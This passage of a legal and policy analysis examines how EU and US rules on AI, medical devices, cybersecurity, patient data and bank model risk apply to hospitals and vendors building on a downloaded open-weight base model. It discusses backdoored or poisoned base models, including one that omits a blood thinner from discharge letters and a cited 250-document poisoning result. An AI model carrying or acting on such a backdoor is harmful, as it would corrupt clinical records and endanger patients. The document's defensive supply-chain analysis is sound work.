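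Under the Act, the company that puts a system on the market is its provider. As provider, the vendor will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and show that its training data is suitable. The documentation must cover any pretrained systems from third parties and how the vendor used or modified them.

The Act's security requirements oblige the provider, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning, which the Act defines as the manipulation of pretrained components. Model poisoning would include a backdoor in Example-8B, so this is the clearest legal duty in either jurisdiction to consider a compromised base model. "Where appropriate" leaves room for argument, and no law can require a test that doesn't exist, but a vendor that did nothing to check its base model would struggle to show that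 it had complied.

The Act is also meant to help the vendor get information from its suppliers. A company that supplies components for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the vendor that covers the information and technical access the vendor needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

Read literally, the rule would require Example AI to have a written agreement with every vendor that builds a high-risk system on its model, including vendors it has never heard of. That seems very hard to enforce. Example AI might try to comply through standard terms that each user accepts before downloading the model, but it's unclear whether these would count. A cautious vendor could ask Example AI for an agreement and keep a record of the reply or the lack of one.

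Products already on sale before the new date are mostly exempt from these duties until their design changes significantly. Replacing the base model could well count as such a change. A vendor that launches in 2027 may therefore get some extra time, but only if it keeps the same base model.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed changing the link between the AI Act and medical device law so that most of the Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices. If legislators accept this, those duties would apply to device makers only through later rules under medical device law.

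### When a modifier becomes a model provider

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. The developer of a closed model has to give companies that build on it documentation of what the model can and can't do, but the developer of a free, open-source model usually doesn't, on the theory that the important information is already public. The open-source developer still has to publish a summary of the model's training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. A vendor that chooses an open model may therefore have a legal right to less information than one that pays for a closed model, even though it has the weights.

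An open-weight model doesn't get this exemption if its licence, for example, bans commercial use or requires separate permission for companies with many users, because the Commission doesn't treat such a licence as open-source. The largest models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk, don't get the exemption under any licence.

A vendor that fine-tunes a model may become a model developer too. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

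The vendor fine-tuned Example-8B on 40,000 pairs of notes and letters. If each pair has 2,500 tokens, the total is 100 million. Suppose Example AI trained the model on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token.

- Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations
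- Share of the original: 4.8 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 7.2 × 10²³ = 1/150,000
- Threshold: one third of 7.2 × 10²³ = 2.4 × 10²³ operations

The size of the model cancels out, so the vendor could get the same answer by dividing 100 million tokens by 15 trillion. It would have to train on 50,000 times as much text to reach the threshold. Training on the letters three times would raise the share only to 1/50,000. Even a company that trained the model further on 100 billion tokens of medical literature would use 1/150 of the original compute.

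If the vendor can't find out or estimate how much compute the developer used, the guidelines set a fixed threshold. For most models, it is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The vendor's fine-tuning would still be almost 7,000 times too small to reach it.

So hospital vendors will almost never become model providers by fine-tuning. If one did, its duties would cover only the modification. For example, it would have to summarize the data it added. The compute test sensibly spares thousands of small companies from rules meant for large developers, but it is a poor measure of safety. Souly and colleagues created a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents, and a vendor could do serious harm with a training run that cost a few hundred dollars. The vendor is responsible for such harm because it sells the finished system, regardless of how much compute it used.

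The hospital's own training on 5,000 pairs is smaller still, though it may acquire other duties by altering the product or running it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected products sold in the EU, but it excludes products that the Medical Device Regulation covers. The Act therefore exempts the insulin product but still covers a drafting tool that doesn't count as a device.

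Oddly, the seller of the less dangerous product will be explicitly required to write an SBOM, but the Medical Device Regulation has no such requirement for the more dangerous one, so a hospital can't cite it to demand an SBOM. The device maker still has to control its suppliers and secure its software, which would be hard without a list of components.

From December 11, 2027, the seller of the drafting tool will have to carefully check outside components, including free, open-source ones, before building them in. It will have to fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. It must also report any vulnerability it finds in a component to whoever maintains that component. The SBOM has to cover at least the product's top-level dependencies.

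The Act defines software as computer code, which may not include model weights, so an SBOM that leaves out Example-8B might satisfy the wording. There is a similar uncertainty about weights in American law.

Since September 11, 2026, sellers have also had to report any vulnerability in their product that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning about it and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the product, whichever part it comes from. If someone were using a backdoor in the weights to alter discharge letters, the vendor would be wise to report it, whether or not weights count as code.

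## What the law asks of hospitals and banks that run models themselves

A hospital might do without the vendor, download Example-8B itself, fine-tune it on its own letters and use the result only on its own wards. Product law mostly binds companies that sell something, and nobody sells this model. The hospital's legal position depends on whether it counts as a manufacturer, and on the separate rules for organisations that hold patient data or run important services.

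### A device that a hospital makes for itself

In the United States, software's intended purpose can make it a medical device, whether or not anyone sells it. A hospital's own letter-drafting model is probably not a device, for the same reasons as a vendor's, but an in-house model that advises on insulin doses could well be one. However, most of the FDA's requirements for new devices depend on commercial distribution, and the agency doesn't require licensed practitioners to register if they make or alter a device solely for their own practice. It takes a similar view of an app that a doctor shares within a group practice. Whether a hospital with 3,000 doctors counts as one practice is much less clear.

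A recent court ruling favours hospitals. In 2024, the FDA issued a rule to regulate tests that laboratories design for their own use as devices. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, reasoning that such tests are professional services, not devices, and the FDA withdrew it that September. A hospital could make a similar argument about a model it never sells. The argument is weaker for software, because Congress has specified which software functions are devices. It would be weaker still if the hospital offered the model to other hospitals.

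The EU has a written exemption for devices that hospitals make and use in-house. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a hospital can use its own device without a certificate from a notified body if it meets these conditions:

- The device stays within the same legal entity, and the hospital doesn't make it on an industrial scale.
- The hospital makes and uses it under a suitable quality management system.
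- The hospital documents why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs at the right level of performance.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and confirms that it meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, or explains any gaps.
- It documents the design, manufacture and performance in enough detail for the authorities to check them.
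- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects faults.

The comparison with products on the market is likely to cause the most trouble. If a vendor already sells a suitable insulin model, a hospital can't easily justify making its own, and a lower price probably isn't enough because the test concerns patients' needs. Sharing an adapter with a neighbouring hospital would break the first condition if the two are separate legal entities. A device is also harder to describe as in-house if an outside contractor quantised the model, which is another reason to do the conversion on the hospital's own machines.

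The exemption covers AI models only by implication. It doesn't mention weights or training data, but the general requirements include state-of-the-art software development and protection against unauthorised access. A hospital that couldn't identify which revision of the base model it used would struggle to document the design.

Under the same regulation, anyone who changes a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. This includes a hospital that adapts a device it bought. If the discharge-summary product were a device, the hospital could take on these duties through its own training at step 4.

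### Patient data under HIPAA

An American hospital that runs a model has legal duties even when the model isn't a medical device. The most important come from the HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic patient information. The rule doesn't mention AI models, but several of its requirements apply to a system that reads patient notes. Some are "required", while others are "addressable", meaning that the hospital must adopt the measure if it is reasonable, or else record why it isn't and use an equivalent where possible.

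| Duty in force | Type | What it means for the discharge-summary model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Required | Assess how the model could expose or corrupt patient data |
| Access controls and activity logs | Required | Control and record who uses systems that hold the training notes |
| Protection from malicious software | Addressable | Guard against harmful code in model files |
| A way to confirm that nobody has altered patient data | Addressable | Hash the frozen training set |
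| Evaluation after operational changes | Required | Review security when a new model arrives |
| Written agreements with companies that handle patient data | Required | Covers a vendor that receives notes, but not Example AI |

The rule fits poisoned training notes fairly well. An insider who changes the notes before fine-tuning is improperly altering patient data, which the hospital must guard against. The rule fits a poisoned base model less well, because a backdoor that leaves a blood thinner out of a new letter doesn't alter an existing record. The rule also defines malicious software as software designed to damage or disrupt a system. A pickle file that installs a remote-access program clearly meets that definition, but weights that produce a bad letter may not. The duty to analyse risks is broad enough to cover all these cases, so a hospital that runs a model on patient notes and leaves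 it out of the analysis is taking both a legal and a clinical risk.

A hospital that sends merged weights to a contractor for quantisation may be sharing patient data even if it sends no patient notes, because a fine-tuned model can leak details from its training data. Unless the hospital has good evidence that its model doesn't leak such details, the cautious course is to sign the agreement with the contractor that HIPAA requires for companies that handle patient data.

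In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed the first major update to the HIPAA Security Rule in over a decade. According to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*, the update would end the distinction between required and addressable measures and make hospitals keep a full inventory of their technology. Hospitals would have to update the inventory at least once a year and install critical security fixes within 15 days. The proposal's explanatory text also treats patient information in AI training data and prediction models as protected, which is the closest HIPAA has come to naming models.

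None of it is law. After receiving nearly 5,000 comments, the department moved its target for finishing the rule from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. Bourque (2026), in *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027*, calls that month a projected publication date. The law firm Clark Hill suggests that the department may be reviewing the whole policy or narrowing the proposal. Even if the department published the rule unchanged in July 2027, hospitals would have about eight months to comply, so the inventory duty wouldn't apply until 2028.

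Some critics say the proposal is vague. *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources* (2026), from the EHR Association, a trade group for makers of electronic record software, objects that hospitals would have to follow "prevailing cryptographic standards" without being told which ones. The objection is reasonable, and it would also apply to a similar rule on models, since there is no single accepted standard for checking a model.

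The department completed a different HIPAA rule in November 2026, but it doesn't replace the delayed security rule. It concerns privacy, including faster access to records and the sharing of health data with apps, according to *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026).

### The end of federal model cards

Until recently, American hospitals could get some information about predictive AI tools through the rules for electronic record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for this software. Developers have a strong reason to take part because hospitals rely on certified products to join Medicare's programmes for sharing health data.

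Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool. These cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its training data, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on what the rules mean for hospitals, compares the attributes to a label. The rules explicitly cover predictive models, which few other laws for hospitals do. But the attributes don't include file hashes or the exact revision of a base model, so they were always more useful for judging a tool's quality than for detecting tampering.

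The duty also does not cover a hospital's own model, because it applies to tools that the software developer supplies as part of a certified product, as ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* explains. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health technology association, counts health systems among the third parties that can make such tools, and notes that certified software must let selected users write or revise the attributes. A hospital could therefore fill in a label for its discharge-summary model, but it is not required to.

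It is also unclear whether a drafting model would count as predictive. Under the definition in C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC’s AI Transparency Regulations* (2024), the technology must support decisions and learn from training data to produce a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis". A letter that repeats a patient's medicines is hard to place in that list, though one that recommends a follow-up scan fits more easily.

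On October 26, 2026, ONC announced the HTI-5 final rule, which removes these duties. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule cuts 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven. One of the revised criteria covers decision support. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the programme will no longer require developers to display the source attributes, keep them up to date or manage the risks of their predictive tools. The old duties end on December 28, 2026.

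ONC proposed the removal because, it said, clinicians rarely opened the labels and the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic accepts that few doctors read the labels at the bedside, but argues that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor AI tools. Most public comments on the proposal opposed the removal. The critics have the better argument about supply chains, because the person deciding whether the hospital should use a model needs a description of its training data, even if a doctor on a night shift doesn't. The FDA also can't fill the gap for tools it doesn't regulate.

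Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes from the federal list into their contracts and ask for them again with every model update. A hospital should add the hashes and base model revision, which the list lacked, but contract terms like these work only for tools it buys.

The nondiscrimination rule still applies directly to hospitals and expressly covers AI. It requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any risk of discrimination. A model file could be altered without producing any discrimination, so the rule does not replace an integrity check.

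### Supply chain security under NIS2

European hospitals have a more direct duty to check where their technology comes from. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, generally covers hospitals and other healthcare providers with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover. It works through national laws, which many countries failed to pass by the October 2024 deadline, so the details vary.

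The directive requires hospitals to secure their supply chains, including their relationships with direct suppliers. A hospital must consider each supplier's particular vulnerabilities, the quality of its products and how securely it develops them. Senior managers must approve and oversee the security measures. For large private hospitals, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

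NIS2 doesn't mention AI models. If a vendor supplies the discharge-summary product, the vendor is plainly a direct supplier, but it's doubtful whether Example AI, the model's developer, is one too. If the hospital downloads the model itself, there is no vendor in between, but the hospital has no agreement with Example AI either. Hugging Face might count as a direct supplier of a download service, but that wouldn't make Example AI a direct supplier.

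Other parts of the directive apply even without a supplier, which makes this uncertainty less important. Hospitals must keep their systems secure when acquiring, developing and maintaining them, and must have policies on access control and asset management. A model on the hospital's server is part of such a system, however it got there. A hospital could reasonably meet these duties by verifying and scanning the model's files and keeping an approved copy, though the directive doesn't prescribe these steps.

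If a compromised model caused a significant incident, the hospital would have to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, normally, a final report within a month of that notification. The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, adds a general duty to protect the integrity of systems that process personal data. This duty also covers models by implication.

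### Hospitals that use or alter high-risk AI

The AI Act names AI systems directly. It calls an organisation that uses one in its work a deployer, and most of a deployer's duties apply only to high-risk systems. When those duties start, on the delayed dates that also apply to vendors, a hospital will have to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign trained people to oversee the system
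- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough
- monitor the system, and stop using it and notify the provider and the authorities if it may be dangerous
- keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months
- tell staff and their representatives before using the system at work

None of these duties directly requires a hospital to examine a model's files, but the vendor's instructions could. If the vendor tells customers to verify a signature before installing each update, that check becomes part of using the system correctly, and so a legal duty. Six months of logs is rather short for investigating a compromised base model, because the compromise may come to light a year after the hospital starts using the model.

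A model that only drafts discharge summaries probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act, since it is neither on the Act's list of high-risk uses nor a device that a notified body must assess. Even an in-house insulin model seems not to be high-risk, because the exemption for in-house devices means that no notified body assesses it. If this reading is right, a hospital that builds its own insulin model could have fewer duties under the Act than one that buys a certified product. That difference is hard to defend on safety grounds, although the medical device rules would still apply to the in-house model.

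The exemption wouldn't cover a model used to decide which emergency patients to treat first, since this use is on the high-risk list. A hospital that built one for itself would be both its provider and its deployer.

A hospital that starts as a deployer can become the provider in three ways: by putting its name on a high-risk system, by substantially modifying one that remains high-risk, or by giving a system that wasn't high-risk a high-risk purpose. A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it in its assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Unlike the test for becoming a provider of a general-purpose model, this test doesn't depend on how much computing the modification uses.

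| What the hospital does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Runs the vendor's certified insulin product unchanged | Deployer |
| Adds local training that the vendor's assessment already covered | Still a deployer |
| Adds training that the vendor never assessed, which makes the advice less accurate | Provider |
| Puts its own name on the insulin product | Provider |
| Uses a general drafting model to rank emergency patients | Provider |
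| Trains the discharge-summary model on its own notes, only to draft letters | No high-risk duties, if the tool was not high-risk before |

The difference between the second and third rows depends on what the vendor planned. A hospital that wants to train an adapter for a certified product should first ask the vendor to include local training in its assessment, with limits on the data, settings and tests. Otherwise, an afternoon of training could make the hospital responsible for the technical documentation, risk management and conformity assessment of the whole product.

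The original provider must give the new provider information and technical access, unless it clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one.

### What voluntary guidance adds

American hospitals also have a growing amount of nonbinding advice on AI. In September 2025, the Joint Commission (the country's best-known hospital accreditor) and the Coalition for Health AI (a group of health systems and technology companies) published guidance on using AI responsibly. Its seven parts cover governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training.

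The guidance explicitly covers AI tools and recommends that hospitals keep monitoring them after launch, which no federal rule now requires for a tool outside the FDA's control. It is much less helpful for checking whether a file is genuine. The coalition's model card is more useful for this because it has a field for naming any foundation model inside a product. A hospital that required the card, with the revision and hashes added, would learn more about a tool's origins than it would from the 31 federal attributes.

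A hospital doesn't currently lose its accreditation for ignoring the Joint Commission's guidance, but the guidance could become an accreditation standard. Hospitals would then take it very seriously, because they use accreditation to show that they meet Medicare's conditions.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with the government on protecting healthcare, is the only one of the three bodies whose programme is built around the threats that most concern a hospital with downloaded weights. In November 2025, it previewed a set of AI security guides planned for 2026. One covers third-party AI risk and supply chain transparency. Other parts of the plan cover AI bills of materials, recovery from compromised models and backups that a hospital can verify.

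When the health department decides on penalties under the HIPAA Security Rule, a 2021 law requires it to consider whether the hospital has had recognised security practices in place for the previous 12 months. These practices are voluntary, and they include those based on the national cybersecurity framework and on joint guidance from government and industry. Following a new AI guide wouldn't necessarily qualify, but a hospital that added its models to an established security programme would have a better case for a lower fine than one that had done nothing.

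### What banks do differently

Banks have dealt with outside technology and faulty models for longer than most hospitals have, and two of their practices seem worth adopting in hospitals. Banks keep a register of technology suppliers, and they validate a model by having people who didn't build it test whether it works.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and other financial firms to keep a register of every contract for a technology service, showing which ones support critical functions. Supervisors collect the registers, so they can see when many banks depend on the same company. In November 2025, they named 19 critical providers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not Hugging Face.

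A register like this would help a hospital quickly identify products from a vendor that had suffered a break-in. But it lists only contracts, so a bank that downloads Example-8B for free and runs it on its own servers has nothing to record. A thousand banks could depend on the same weights without any supervisor seeing the connection in their registers. If a vendor sells a service built on Example-8B, the register should show the vendor but may not show the base model.

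DORA also applies to downloaded models through its rules on assets and software. Banks must keep inventories of their information and technology assets, which should include a model however they got it. Detailed rules under DORA require banks to take measures against the manipulation of systems during development and deployment, and to test software before using it, including source code from open-source projects where feasible. Weights aren't source code, so these rules cover models by implication, but a bank would still find it hard to justify putting unchecked files into production. The asset inventory is more useful than the supplier register for tracing a compromised model, provided it records which earlier models each model was built from.

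American banks follow the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Fed issued with two other agencies on April 17 to replace guidance from 2011. It describes how a bank should develop, test, document and monitor the models behind its decisions. Reviewers need enough expertise to challenge a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. A bank generally validates a model before first using it. It then compares the model's outputs with actual outcomes and keeps monitoring the model for a decline in performance.

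Much of this suits the discharge-summary model. The person who trained the adapter shouldn't be the one who approves it, and reviewers could compare the drafts with the letters doctors signed. The agencies also recommend looking at risk across all of a bank's models, including their reliance on shared data or methods. In a hospital, five systems built on one base model would carry this kind of shared risk.

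Validation requirements cover a model obtained without a contract more easily than register requirements do. The guidance applies its principles to products from vendors and other third parties, including "data, parameter values, or complete models", and doesn't limit validation to products the bank has paid for. A bank should try to understand the product's design and development data, and should document and evaluate any changes it makes for its own business. Validators of an open model would have its weights, which vendors often withhold, but their independence wouldn't help them guess a backdoor's trigger.

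However, the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a bank's conventional fraud-detection model, but not an open-weight language model that drafts letters to customers. The agencies still expect banks to use their own risk management to determine suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Failing to follow it doesn't by itself lead to supervisory criticism, though unsafe practices or violations of law can.

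OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced that the agencies planned to seek public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. Examiners have begun asking banks about AI during routine inspections, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. By October, regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six sources in Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes's *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (2026). Examiners' questions can change what a bank does even without a binding rule, because the bank has to be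 ready to answer them.

A hospital could adopt both the register and validation without waiting for a law. It would need to organize the register by model instead of by contract, so that it includes free downloads, and to validate generative models despite the exclusion for banks.

### Which checks the hospital must do

The table applies if the discharge-summary model only drafts letters for doctors to check and is neither a medical device nor a high-risk AI system. "Mandatory" means a law requires the task itself. "Implied" means a general duty covers the task, so the hospital would need a good reason to leave it out. "Voluntary" means the hospital may skip the task without breaking any of the rules described here, though contracts can add duties.

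| Check | Hospital in the United States | Hospital in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the publisher, signature and hashes | Voluntary | Implied by NIS2 |
| Scan model files for harmful code | Implied by HIPAA | Implied by NIS2 |
| Control who can change training notes with patient data | Mandatory under HIPAA | Mandatory under NIS2 and the GDPR |
| Hash the frozen training set | Implied by HIPAA | Implied by the GDPR |
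| List the model in an inventory | Implied by HIPAA's risk analysis | Implied by NIS2 |
| Record its ancestors in a bill of materials | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Sign a data agreement with the contractor | Mandatory if the weights contain patient data | Mandatory if the weights contain patient data |
| Test the quantised file on clinical cases | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Search for backdoors | Voluntary | Voluntary |
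| Monitor the letters for errors | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Plan how to work without the model | Implied by HIPAA | Implied by NIS2 |
| Report a compromise | Mandatory if it causes a reportable breach of patient data | Mandatory if it causes a significant incident or a reportable data breach |
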